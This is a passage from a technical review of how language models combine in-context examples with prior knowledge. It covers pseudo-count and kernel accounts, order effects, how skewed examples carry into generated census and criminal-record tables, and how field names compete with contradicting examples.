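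Gupta and colleagues, however, estimated γ from 100 flips in which the probability of heads changed from 75 to 25 percent halfway through. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found discount factors below 1 in three families of small open models, using die rolls and draws from a normal distribution, but the probabilities in their sequences also changed halfway through. Discounting old evidence is sensible when the source can change, and a Bayesian learner that expected such changes would do it too. Table rows usually come from a single population in no particular order, and models may discount less when the examples show no sign of a shift.

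### Undershooting and overshooting

Later work found errors in both directions. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The true rate of heads was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. As the flips accumulated, they asked each model to predict the next one by answering A or B, and recorded the probability it gave to the letter that stood for heads. They asked each question twice, swapping the letters the second time, to cancel any preference for one letter.

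They compared the results with a pseudo-count model in which p is 0.5 and A is 2. After 75 heads in 100 flips, this model gives heads a probability of 76/102, or about 0.75. The language models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models separated the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, as if A were far above 2, while the larger models often pushed theirs towards 0 or 1.

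No pseudo-count can describe overshooting, because a weighted average of the prior and the observed frequency has to lie between them. If a model with a prior of 0.5 gave heads a probability of 0.95 after 75 heads in 100 flips, the formula for A would return −44.

The wording of the question might explain some of the overshooting. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, the best prediction for every flip is heads. A model that puts nearly all its probability on heads therefore answers "Predict the next flip" well, but it would generate too many heads if used to simulate the coin. The prompts also gave a running total, such as "75 heads, 25 tails", so the models didn't need to count. Their errors were therefore mostly in turning known frequencies into probabilities.

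Accuracy also depended on how the flips were divided among messages. Qwen 2.5 3B's predictions were off by an average of 26 points with one flip per message, 15 points with ten per message, and 18 points with all 100 in a single message. The evidence was the same each time, so a pseudo-count estimated in one format may not hold in another. The difference between formats was smaller in larger models.

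Plain sequences produced a much closer match. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B on random strings of 0s and 1s, and on random strings with four different digits, and read the probabilities for the next digit. The reference was a pseudo-count model with half an imaginary example per digit, so A was 1 with two different digits and 2 with four. After 256 digits, the average TVD from the reference was 0.03 to 0.04 for strings of 0s and 1s and 0.06 to 0.08 for strings with four different digits.

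By that point, copying the observed frequencies would give nearly the same predictions as the reference, so the short strings better distinguish the two. After a single example from four possible digits, copying would give the other three zero probability, while the reference gives them a combined probability of 0.5. The models gave unseen digits up to 0.68. With four examples, the models' predictions, averaged over different orders of the examples, were still closer to the pseudo-count reference than to the observed frequencies.

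Samanta and colleagues tested the same two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The contrast suggests that a model can combine a weak prior with observed frequencies quite accurately when it continues a sequence, but less accurately when asked for a prediction in a conversation. Prompts for generating tables resemble both cases, since they contain an instruction, but the instruction is to produce more items like those shown. The digits had no meaning, which probably kept the prior weak. Models have far more prior knowledge about occupations, and these experiments cannot show how large A would be for them.

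### Number draws and the kernel account

Numerical fields need different treatment because nearby values are related. If the examples include people aged 31 and 34, then 33 is a plausible age even if no example shows it. A pseudo-count model with a separate count for each age cannot represent this relationship.

In *Density estimation with LLMs*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral models predict numbers from earlier draws. They gave the models a plain list of up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn from a known distribution, with no instructions. The models wrote each number one digit at a time, so the researchers read the probability of each first digit and multiplied it by the probability of each second digit that could follow. This gave a probability for every number from 0 to 99.

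With very few draws, the predicted distribution was nearly flat. With more draws, it moved towards the true distribution, and all the models followed similar paths. For Llama 2 13B, accuracy usually stopped improving after about 200 draws.

The researchers compared this process with *kernel density estimation*, a standard statistical method that works as follows:

1. Place a small bump, called a kernel, over each observed number.
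2. Add the bumps together and divide by the number of draws, so that the total probability is 1.
3. Use narrower bumps as the number of draws grows, because more data can support finer detail.

In symbols, the estimated density at x after n draws X₁ … Xₙ is

p̂(x) = (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xᵢ) / h)

where K is the shape of the bump and h is its width.

Suppose the draws are 31, 34 and 62, and each bump is flat and covers seven whole numbers. The bumps over 31 and 34 both cover 33, so its probability is 2/3 × 1/7, or about 0.10. No bump covers 50, so its probability is 0. A pseudo-count model with one imaginary draw for each of the 100 numbers would give both 33 and 50 a probability of 1/103, because neither was drawn.

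Such a model also learns slowly. One imaginary draw per number makes A equal to 100, so even after 200 real draws the examples have a weight of only two thirds. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, this model was the slowest to approach bell-shaped targets.

To see how closely a kernel method could reproduce the language models' predictions, the researchers fitted the width and shape of the bump after each new draw. The shape parameter s gives a flat box when very large, a bell curve at 2, and a sharper peak with longer tails at 1. Values below 1 make the peak sharper still and the tails longer. For Llama 2 13B and a narrow bell-shaped target, s rose from about 0.1 to about 1 as draws accumulated. So early on, each draw strongly raised the probability of numbers very close to it and spread the rest thinly over a wide range.

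The bumps also narrowed faster than in the standard method, where the width is proportional to n to the power −1/5 and so falls to about a third of its starting value after 200 draws. With these two fitted quantities, the kernel formula matched the language models' predictions closely but not exactly. It could not reproduce the model with one pseudo-count per number, so its good fit to the language models was not simply due to its flexibility.

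The kernel account describes the models' output but not the computation that produces it. Liu and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that make a token more likely if it followed similar text earlier in the prompt. They speculate that a related component might also raise the probability of similar numbers.

Smoothing distorts the predictions when the true distribution has sharp edges. For numbers spread evenly over a wide range, Llama 2's predictions first approached a bell curve, then slowly flattened as it saw more draws. A user who gives a model a few dozen ages spread evenly from 20 to 65 might therefore get too many people in the middle of the range. Distributions with frequent extreme values made the predictions more erratic.

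The lists had no field names, and the models started with almost no preference among the numbers. A field called "age" or "income" brings a prior that the kernel formula has no term for. For estimating a pseudo-count for such a field, broad bands such as ages 30 to 39 make more sense than individual numbers, because draws of 31 and 34 then support the same band.

### The order of the examples

The pseudo-count formula depends on how many examples show a value, not on where they appear. The same is true of any Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent draws from one source. Statisticians call a sequence *exchangeable* if every ordering has the same probability.

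If a language model discounts earlier examples, their order can affect its prediction. After ten heads followed by ten tails, or the reverse, an ordinary pseudo-count model with p = 0.5 predicts heads with probability 0.5. With the γ of 0.88 fitted to Llama 3.1 8B and a negligible prior, the probability of heads would be 0.22 if the heads came first and 0.78 if the tails came first.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property described in the first section, as every exchangeable model must. They gave models 50 coin flips and had them generate either 25 or 100 more, then checked whether the results drifted more than a Bayesian learner's would by chance. The models included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

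Most models passed with 25 new flips, though GPT-4 failed on some coins. Failures were more common with 100 flips. With draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, even over a run half as long as the list of examples. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed with short text records listing each patient's symptom and disease. These records are closer to table rows than coin flips or number draws are. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

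Small errors can build up over a long run. A model with a 1 percent chance of going off track at each step would do so in 22 percent of 25-step runs and 63 percent of 100-step runs. The researchers used short runs and removed outliers partly for this reason, so the failures on normal draws are harder to attribute to accumulated errors than the failures over 100 coin flips.

Asking for hundreds of synthetic records in one call is therefore riskier than asking for a few at a time, because each new record becomes part of the context for the next. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) raises the same concern about simulated populations in which a model generates people one after another. Models can also copy the order of the examples. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that generated samples often followed ordering patterns similar to those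 in the prompt, so examples sorted by age might lead to output sorted by age. Generating many records in one call would also distort estimates of a prior's strength made with the method of Aswadi and colleagues.

Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, but argue that what matters in practice is how much this reduces accuracy. They measure accuracy by log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to what comes next. For the digit strings described earlier, log loss was only 0.01 to 0.04 bits per prediction higher than the Bayesian reference after 256 digits. They also prove that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples gives a loss no higher than the average loss of the individual orders.

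The same researchers traced the order effects to *positional encoding*, the signal that marks each token's position in a transformer's input. Small transformers trained without this signal made the same predictions for every order of the examples. In Qwen 2.5 7B, restarting the position numbers at each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, but made the predictions slightly less accurate.

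Further training can also teach a model when to ignore the order of earlier observations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports tests of models fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. For these tests, researchers shuffled each participant's earlier trials 50 times. The models' predictions hardly changed in a task where the order carried no information, but did change in one where each question depended on the previous answer.

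How well the pseudo-count approximation works therefore depends on the data. Chlon and colleagues found small penalties with strings of single digits, while Falck and colleagues saw clearer failures with numbers and text records.

### What order effects do to the pseudo-count

If order matters, a single prompt no longer gives a reliable estimate of A, because the result depends partly on which examples came last. Shuffling the examples before every call and pooling the generated records solves this part of the problem. The estimate of A then describes the model's average response over many orders.

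Even with shuffling, A is not constant. Suppose a model starts with a prior worth 20 examples but discounts everything by a factor of γ = 0.88 each time it reads another example. The table shows the results a researcher would get by averaging over many orders.

| k | Weight on examples if A stays at 20 | Weight on examples with discounting | A estimated from the discounted output |
|---|---|---|---|
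| 5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 80 | 0.80 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

The discounting reduces the weight of the prior as well as that of older examples, so the estimated pseudo-count falls as k grows. At k = 80, output averaged across prompts would match the prompt distribution almost perfectly, but the output from each prompt would still lean towards its last few examples. A user could therefore get the right frequencies overall by shuffling the examples between calls, but reusing a single order would consistently skew the table.

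An estimate of A should therefore be reported with the model, the prompt format, the values of k and the amount of variation between orders. A simple check for that variation is to swap two examples and calculate the TVD between the predictions before and after the swap, as in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026). If the variation is small and A is about the same at every k, the pseudo-count can reasonably predict the effect of more examples. If A falls as k grows, discounting is one possible cause. If A rises, each added example has less effect than the formula predicts, and extrapolating from a small k would overstate how closely the output will eventually match the examples.

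## How generated tables follow their examples as the number grows

Generating tables involves difficulties that are mostly absent from coin flips and digit strings. A census record in the *Adult* format has fifteen interdependent fields, and models have already learned a good deal about the population it describes. Recasens and colleagues measured how far skewed examples shift the output in this setting. The October 2026 revision of their paper covers four open models: IBM's Granite-8B, Alibaba's Qwen-70B, and two from France's Mistral AI, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B.

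In their basic experiment, the examples are records that the model generated, with one field changed in a chosen share of them. For instance, they might set race to Black in 48 of 80 records and leave the other fields alone. They raise that share in steps, generate 5,000 records at each step, and compare the results with the corrected reference distribution, which uses unaltered examples.

Generating 5,000 records at two per call takes 2,500 calls. The researchers redraw the examples every ten calls, so each result averages over 250 sets of examples. This cancels much of the order effect seen with coin flips, along with the chance effects of which records were drawn.

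The prompt also contains two instructions that can conflict, one to use the model's "knowledge of adult income data" and the other to "mirror the causal structure and feature-label distributions of the provided examples".

### The mixture equation and the propagation slope

Recasens and colleagues describe the output as a mixture of two parts:

output ≈ (1 − αₖ) × prior + αₖ × Φ(prompt distribution)

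Here αₖ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures the overall strength of k examples. Φ represents how the model changes the prompt distribution when imitating it, such as by smoothing or exaggerating it. If Φ leaves the distribution unchanged, the equation reduces to the pseudo-count model, with αₖ equal to k/(A + k).

The researchers do not estimate αₖ, and no one could determine it from the outputs alone without knowing Φ. For example, craft workers might make up 10 percent of the prior, 50 percent of the examples and 30 percent of the output. In that case, αₖ could be 0.5 if Φ copies the examples exactly, 1 if Φ turns 50 percent into 30, or 0.25 if Φ exaggerates 50 percent to 90.

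They measure the propagation slope instead. For each level of skew they calculate how far the prompt distribution has drifted from the reference, and how far the output has drifted from it. They then check whether the points fall on a line:

output drift ≈ slope × prompt drift

The drift score is the average TVD over the categorical fields plus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over the numerical ones. Both measures are 0 for identical distributions and grow as the distributions become more different.

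If Φ copies exactly, the slope for categorical fields is αₖ. The examples then shift every value's share by αₖ times the difference between the prompt and the reference, so the TVD scales by the same factor. Jensen–Shannon divergence instead grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so a model that followed the examples halfway on a numerical field would show about a quarter of the prompt's divergence. A straight line is therefore to be expected when a categorical field such as race is skewed, but less so when ages or incomes are.

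The slope measures how far the output drifts from the reference shares relative to how far the prompt does, regardless of direction. For example, suppose a town's reference shares are 60 percent professionals, 30 percent sales workers and 10 percent craft workers, and the prompt moves 30 points from professionals to craft workers. An output with 45 percent professionals and 25 percent craft workers has followed the examples halfway. If the output instead has 75 percent professionals and 15 percent sales workers, the share of professionals has moved in the wrong direction. Both outputs have drifted by 0.15 against the prompt's 0.30, so both give a slope of 0.5.

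Averaging over fields also makes the score hard to interpret. The *Adult* prompt has nine categorical fields, so raising one group's share from 10 to 60 percent produces a TVD of 0.5 in the race field but adds only 0.056 to the drift score. Unrelated changes in the other fields could easily add as much. Recasens and colleagues therefore also plot the group's share in the output against its share in the prompt. This plot shows the direction of the change and is more informative than the drift score.

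### The share of one group

In all four models, the proportion of Black people in the generated census records rose linearly with the proportion in the examples. As the number of examples increased from 20 to 80, the output's distribution moved closer to that of the examples. Qwen-70B and Mixtral-8x7B came close to copying the examples' statistics.

The pseudo-count model predicts both results. For each number of examples k, it gives a straight line whose slope is the weight on the examples. This line crosses the line of perfect copying where the examples agree with the prior, and adding examples rotates it about that point towards perfect copying. With the pseudo-count of 20 used earlier, the slope would be 0.5 at k = 20 and 0.8 at k = 80. Recasens and colleagues did not test whether a single pseudo-count fits all their lines.

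More examples reduce random error in the output but increase error from a biased source. Suppose a quarter of a town's workers are craft workers, and a user draws examples at random. The standard error of the craft workers' share of the examples is about 10 points with 20 examples and 5 points with 80. With the slopes just given, about 5 points of error would carry over to the output with 20 examples and 4 points with 80. But if the user's records came from a source that overstates the share of craft workers by 20 points, 10 points of that error would carry over with 20 examples and 16 points with 80.

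The drift score changed less regularly than the group shares. It rose less for gender than for race, and it was noisier for gender in the two smallest models. Qwen-70B's drift for race did not follow a straight line. Recasens and colleagues attribute the difference between gender and race to an interaction between the examples and the model's prior, but they don't specify what that interaction is.

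Arithmetic may explain part of the difference between gender and race. If half of the reference records are women, making every example a woman raises their share by only 0.5, whereas the share of a group that starts at 10 percent could rise by 0.9. This would lower the drift in the prompt as well, so it would not change the slope. The order of the fields might change it. In these records the model writes "relationship", with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", before "gender". Once it has written "Husband", its prior strongly favours "Male", however many women the examples contain. No earlier field indicates a person's race so clearly.

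The smooth response seen for race and gender, which have only a few values each, may not extend to fields with many more values. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models reproduced a job field at a near-random level no matter how many examples they received.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of these experiments with far larger values of k or with the strongest commercial models. The pseudo-count model predicts a slope of 0.98 at k = 1,000 for a field with an A of 20. However, in the coin-flip experiments, some models gave less weight to older examples, and for such models the later records in a prompt this long would count for much more than the earlier ones.

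### Income within each gender

Changing a group's share tests only a marginal distribution. To test a relation between fields, Recasens and colleagues varied the proportion of women in the examples who earned more than $50,000 and kept that proportion at one half for men. They used 80 examples and asked for one man and one woman in each call. This fixed the gender balance of the output, so any change in income had to come from within the groups.

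Every model raised or lowered women's incomes in line with the examples. The examples for men had not changed, but Mistral-7B still shifted men's incomes noticeably in the same direction as women's. Mixtral-8x7B shifted them the same way, but much less, and Qwen-70B hardly changed them.

This spillover is evidence about Φ, because it means the model carries some of what it learns about one group over to the other. If the model simply mixed its prior with an exact copy of the examples, the proportion of high earners among generated men would depend only on the prior and on the men in the prompt, and changing the women's records would not affect it.

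Sharing information between groups can be sensible when there are few examples. If 40 of the 80 records describe men, and 50 percent of those men have high incomes, the standard error of the men's rate is about 8 percentage points. A statistician might reasonably combine that rate with the overall rate. Suppose a model gives the two rates equal weight. If the women's rate in the examples rises from 50 to 90 percent, the overall rate rises from 50 to 70 percent, and the model's estimate for men rises from 50 to 60 percent.

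Another possible cause is that the model writes the man's and the woman's records in the same call, so the first record is in context when it writes the second. High incomes in the women's records could then directly raise the incomes it generates for the men, at least if the women's records came first.

Recasens and colleagues conclude that larger models separate the groups more precisely. They base this mainly on Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, which come from the same company but differ in design as well as size, and on Qwen-70B, which was also trained differently. Showing that size is the reason would require comparing several sizes of the same model.

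### Gender and race together

The researchers then divided the census records into four groups by gender and race, and asked for one record from each group in every call. The models also reproduced income differences between these groups. A skew specific to one combination of gender and race can therefore reach the output even though it is not visible in any single field of the examples.

The examples contain less evidence about each combination of values than about a whole field. If the 80 records are evenly divided, 40 describe each gender and 20 describe each of the four groups. A model that learned about every group separately, with a pseudo-count of 20 for each, would give the examples a weight of 0.80 for a single field, 0.67 for income within a gender and 0.50 for income within a combination. Finer divisions leave even fewer examples per combination. *Adult* has 14 occupations, two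 genders and two levels of income, which make 56 combinations, so 80 examples would average fewer than two for each.

### Skewed examples among real ones

In these controlled experiments, all the examples came from the model's own output. A second set was closer to ordinary use because the unaltered examples came from real tables. The researchers replaced 30 or 60 percent of the 80 examples with skewed records that tied one group to a particular outcome, then measured the gap between that group's rate of the outcome and everyone else's.

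The experiments used *Adult* and three other tables, *Compas*, *Diabetes* and *Thyroid*. *Compas* holds criminal records and shows whether each defendant reoffended within two years. *Diabetes* and *Thyroid* are medical tables. The group in question is African-American defendants in *Compas* and younger adults in the two medical tables.

The table below gives the gaps with real examples, then with 48 of the 80 examples skewed. More negative numbers mean the output has moved further in the direction of the skew. The second column gives the gap across all 80 examples in the skewed prompt.

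| Table | Skewed prompt | Granite-8B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | Qwen-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult* | −0.84 | −0.17 to −0.59 | −0.15 to −0.23 | −0.17 to −0.33 | −0.11 to −0.36 |
| Compas | −0.36 | −0.13 to −0.33 | −0.19 to −0.43 | −0.14 to −0.41 | −0.51 to −0.85 |
| Diabetes | −0.32 | 0.21 to −0.03 | 0.25 to −0.02 | 0.33 to 0.12 | 0.70 to 0.20 |
| Thyroid | −0.52 | 0.22 to −0.27 | 0.44 to −0.08 | 0.14 to −0.11 | 0.39 to −0.21 |

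The output moved in the direction of the skew in all 16 cases, and in six of the eight medical ones the gap changed sign. So 48 skewed examples among 80 were usually enough to reverse a relation the model would otherwise have generated. But on the two medical tables, the gap moved only a third to two thirds of the way from its starting value to its value in the skewed prompt.

These distances are approximate. The prompt figures appear to come from one set of 80 examples for each table, so they could be off by 10 points or more. The sizes of the shifts for *Adult* are also uncertain, because a separate statistical analysis in the paper gives much larger ones. For Qwen-70B with 30 percent skewed examples, that analysis gives a confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.84, while the main results show a shift of 0.24. The direction of the shift is the same in both.

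Compas is the exception to the general undershooting, as three of the four models produced a wider gap than the skewed prompt contained. Qwen-70B's gap was more than twice as wide as the prompt's, so it greatly exaggerated the relation between race and reoffending, although it had nearly copied a group's share of the census records. Even when all its examples were real, Qwen-70B produced a gap of −0.51, compared with −0.13 to −0.19 for the other models. The examples cannot explain this difference, because all four models received examples from the same table.

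An earlier version of the paper tested Granite-8B, Mixtral-8x22B and Llama-70B on Compas. Llama-70B's gap was 0.69 with real examples and almost 1 when 40 percent of the examples were skewed, meaning that nearly everyone in one group reoffended and nearly nobody in the other did. When all the examples were skewed, the gap fell to 0.02 because the reoffending rate was close to 100 percent in both groups. Llama-70B apparently generated the same outcome for everyone once the prompt no longer showed a contrast between the groups.

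Mixtral-8x22B responded similarly, but Granite-8B kept the groups distinct, and its gap rose to 0.82. This complicates the conclusion that larger models are better at confining a pattern to one group. They may do so only while the prompt still contains examples of the other groups.

### Why ordinary checks miss the shift

People often train classifiers on synthetic records. On Compas, the gap in Granite-8B's output went from −0.13 with real examples to −0.25 with 30 percent skewed examples and −0.33 with 60 percent. The researchers trained a classifier on each generated table and tested it on real defendants. Macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both outcomes equal weight, changed little (0.59, 0.56 and 0.57, in the same order). But the gap in the classifier's predictions was −0.12 with real examples, −0.32 with 30 percent skewed examples and −0.29 with 60 percent.

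A classifier trained on real Compas records scored only 0.62, so reoffending is hard to predict from these fields even with real training data. A model that relies more on race and less on criminal history can make different mistakes without making many more.

Comparing each generated field with its real counterpart can be just as misleading. On Compas, as the skew in Qwen-70B's prompt increased, the average TVD between the generated and real categorical fields fell from 0.19 to 0.11. By this measure the generated table became more realistic, even though its racial gap widened from −0.51 to −0.85. The numerical fields did become less realistic, but a user with only 80 real records would struggle to measure such changes reliably.

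Skewing the examples changed the relation the researchers targeted but left relations between other fields mostly intact. They measured how much the strength of association between pairs of fields differed between the generated and real versions of *Adult*. For Qwen-70B, the skew raised the average difference from 0.08 to 0.23 for the targeted group and its outcome, but only from 0.11 to 0.12 among the untouched fields.

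Skew in the generated data does not always carry over to the classifier trained on it. In another test, on a bank's marketing records, the gap in the generated data widened for both Granite-8B and Mixtral-8x7B, but the classifier's gap grew only modestly with Granite-8B's data and stayed near its starting level with Mixtral-8x7B's.

### Removing the instruction and balancing the examples

Recasens and colleagues tested whether the models followed the examples only because of the prompt's instruction to mirror the examples' distributions. They removed that instruction and asked Mistral-7B and Granite-8B for two realistic records based on the model's knowledge of recidivism data. In this test, on Compas with 80 examples, the gap still widened substantially as the share of skewed examples rose, and accuracy again stayed stable.

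The shorter prompt still included the word "real" to describe the examples, which could lead the model to imitate them. The test also covered only the smaller models and one table. Even so, the test shows that these two models did not need to be told to match the examples' frequencies.

An attempt to undo the skew shows the prior more directly. Starting from a prompt with 30 percent skewed records, the researchers removed examples one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal brought the gap closest to zero. They stopped when the gap within the prompt was at most 0.02, so the remaining examples showed almost no difference between the groups.

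With these balanced examples, Qwen-70B's gap on *Adult* shrank from −0.35 to −0.05, but its gap on *Compas* shrank only from −0.72 to −0.61. Granite-8B and Mixtral-8x7B also kept gaps of about −0.2 on *Compas*. Balancing the examples should have removed most of Qwen-70B's *Compas* gap if the model had only been exaggerating differences in them, so the remaining gap points to a strong prior about race and reoffending. The other fields may also have contributed, since some skewed records remained and their criminal histories could still hint at race. Removing examples also shortened the prompt, which would give the prior more weight.

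Recasens and colleagues also kept the skewed examples and added an instruction to assign the outcome equally often to all races. For Qwen-70B on Compas, this shrank the gap from −0.72 to −0.06, far more than balancing the examples did. But the macro F1 of a classifier trained on the records fell from 0.56 to 0.39, so the generated records lost much of their information about who reoffends. The instruction had less effect on the other models' Compas gaps, which shrank from −0.25 to −0.19 for Granite-8B and to −0.18 for Mixtral-8x7B. On Adult, Mixtral-8x7B's gap did not change.

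## When examples contradict what field names and labels mean

After Recasens and colleagues balanced the examples in a *Compas* prompt, Qwen-70B still generated records in which African-American defendants reoffended at a different rate from everyone else. The field names and values may have been enough to produce this difference. The experiment could not measure how strongly they influenced the output, because real records differ in many ways at once. A cleaner test uses examples that follow one relation and field names that suggest another, then repeats the prompt with the same numbers but without the names.

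Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, ran tests of this kind on three proprietary models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and two with downloadable weights (DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B). Each prompt contained several complete records and one with a numerical field missing, which the model had to fill in with a single number. This resembles generating the last field of a record. The temperature was 0, so the results show each model's most likely answer, not the spread of answers it would generate. These models are also much newer than the 7-to-70-billion-parameter models that provide most of the evidence on whole tables.

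### What names add to a few examples

The researchers first used 20 real tables from nine domains, including structural engineering, biomedicine and bike hire. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always giving the average, and negative for worse ones.

With five examples, field names raised the median R² from 0.003 to 0.346. With 100 examples, they raised it by only 0.04. The names were not much use alone, since the median R² with no examples was −0.335. The language models evidently used the names to infer roughly how the fields were related, and a few examples to infer the scale. Conventional machine-learning methods, which were given only the numbers, had a median R² of −0.081 with five examples, but with 100 they did almost as well as the language models.

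To find out what the names contributed, Ma and colleagues altered the prompts with five examples in three ways.

| Prompt | Gain in R² over the same values without names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | 0.343 |
| Correct names, each column multiplied by a hidden factor | 0.234 |
| The table's own names, attached to the wrong fields | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated table | −0.063 |

The models kept most of the gain when the values were on the wrong scale, so they were using more than typical magnitudes. They lost almost all of it when the names were attached to the wrong fields. General knowledge of the table's subject therefore helps little unless each name matches its column.

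Asking the models to treat the names as informative added only 0.014. Letting them reason before answering made no consistent difference, raising R² in 49 of 100 combinations of model and table. Memorised tables are unlikely to explain the results, because the models also did about as well as the conventional methods on the six tables that became public after the models' training ended.

In all 20 tables, though, the correct names and the examples pointed to the same relation. A good prediction could have come from either.

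### Letting only the names decide

Ma and colleagues separated the two with 25 tasks based on textbook formulas. In one of these, a beam bends under a load, and the amount of bending depends on its width and depth:

deflection = C / (width × depth³)

Depth affects the result far more than width, but every example described a beam whose width and depth were equal. For a beam measuring x by x, the formula gives C/x⁴, where C is a constant that the prompt does not reveal. Swapping the roles of width and depth gives the same result, so the examples fit both versions equally well and the model can only tell which is right from the field names.

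The model then had to predict the deflection of beams with unequal sides, such as one 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep and another 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. The first beam bends a quarter as much as the second under the correct formula, but four times as much under the swapped one.

The researchers summarised each such pair of predictions as a *relation score*:

T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

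Here ŷ is the model's prediction, f is the correct formula, and u and v are the two measurements. If the model predicts 3 mm for the first beam and 12 mm for the second, T is 1. If it predicts 12 mm and 3 mm, T is −1. T is 0 when the predictions are equal and 0.5 when they are 4 mm and 8 mm.

The median score was positive for all 25 tasks when the names were correct and negative for all 25 when the researchers swapped the two names and changed nothing else. It was almost exactly 0 when neutral descriptions replaced the names. The names therefore determined which relation the models applied, though not always completely. Swapping them lowered the score in 92 percent of paired comparisons but reversed its sign in only 69 percent.

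### Adding examples that contradict the names

In 12 of the tasks, the researchers then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. For the beam task, these examples had beams with unequal sides and deflections calculated from the swapped formula, as if width were the side that mattered most. In the rest of the discussion of this study, k counts only the contradicting examples.

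When all five examples followed the swapped formula, the median score fell from 0 to −0.86 without names and from 0.89 to −0.24 with them. The examples lowered the score in both cases, but the final score was much less negative with names.

*Prior weight* expresses this resistance as a share:

prior weight = (T_named − T_anonymous) / (1 − T_anonymous)

The denominator is the distance from the score without names to 1, the score of a model that follows the names completely. The numerator is how much of that distance the names make up. With five contradicting examples, the prior weight is

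(−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86) = 0.33

so the names still accounted for a third of the prediction even though every example contradicted them. With one contradicting example, the scores of 0.56 and 0 give a weight of 0.56. The average over one to five examples was 0.43.

Models differ widely around that average. The table shows scores when four of the five examples contradict the field names or labels, and the prior weight averaged over one to five contradicting examples.

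| Model | Named, k = 0 | Named, k = 4 | Anonymous, k = 4 | Average prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.00 | 0.34 | −0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | −0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | −0.08 | −0.84 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.62 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Ma and colleagues suggest choosing a model with a low prior weight when new data are likely to depart from established knowledge. Prior weight measures only the effect of the names, so users also need to check the score without names to see whether a model learns from examples at all. In the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 had by far the lowest prior weight, but with names and four contradicting examples it had moved no further towards the swapped formula than GPT-5.2 had. It made little use of either the names or the examples.

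The differences between tasks were just as large. The prior weight was 0.17 for a formula that combines bending and twisting forces on a shaft. It was 1.00 for the shear strength of soil, a formula that adds the soil's cohesion to about a third of the pressure on it. A weight of 1.00 means that the typical prediction still followed the field names when all five examples contradicted them. The soil formula may be more familiar, which is one possible reason for the difference. A single prior weight for a model would be a poor guide to how it treats a particular pair of fields.

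The researchers also ran the 12 tasks with 20 examples in the prompt, varying the number that contradicted the names from 0 to 20. The prior weight fell towards 0 as that number increased. For every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, the error measured against the original formula rose from 17–23 percent to 41–49 percent. Strong priors were useful as long as the examples did not settle which formula applied. When no examples contradicted the names, the error was 17 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 46 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

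### An observer with two hypotheses

To describe this decline, Ma and colleagues used a Bayesian learner that considers only two possibilities, the original formula and the swapped one. It works like the earlier learner that had to decide whether a town was an "office" or a "trades" town. After k contradicting examples, the probability it gives to the original formula is

σ(a − kb), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

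The names determine a, the log odds in favour of the original formula before any contradicting examples. Without names, a is 0. Each contradicting example lowers the log odds by b, so after k of them the log odds are a − kb. The researchers assumed that a model's prediction is an average of the two formulas on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their probabilities. The relation score is then 2σ(a − kb) − 1, where σ is the logistic function.

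The two formulas are equally likely when a − kb = 0, so the tipping point is at k = a/b. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, started with a median probability of 0.92 for the original formula, or odds of 11.5 to 1. Each contradicting example divided those odds by 1.52. Five examples reduce them to 1.4 to 1 and six to 0.93 to 1, so the tipping point is just under six examples.

| Model | Starting probability of the original formula | Factor by which each example divides the odds | Approximate tipping point |
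|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.92 | 1.52 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 1.58 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 6 |

The tipping points are rough because each is the ratio of two medians over the 12 tasks. They show that a weak prior does not guarantee an early switch. GPT-5.2 started with more confidence in the names than Qwen3.5-397B did, but switched sooner because it learned more from each example.

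Past the tipping point, the prior's influence falls much faster for this learner than in the pseudo-count model. After 20 contradicting examples, the values fitted to Gemini give the original formula a probability of 0.3 percent. In the pseudo-count model, a prior worth six imaginary examples would still have a weight of 23 percent. Pseudo-counts suit a model that estimates how common something is, but here the model has to choose between two rules.

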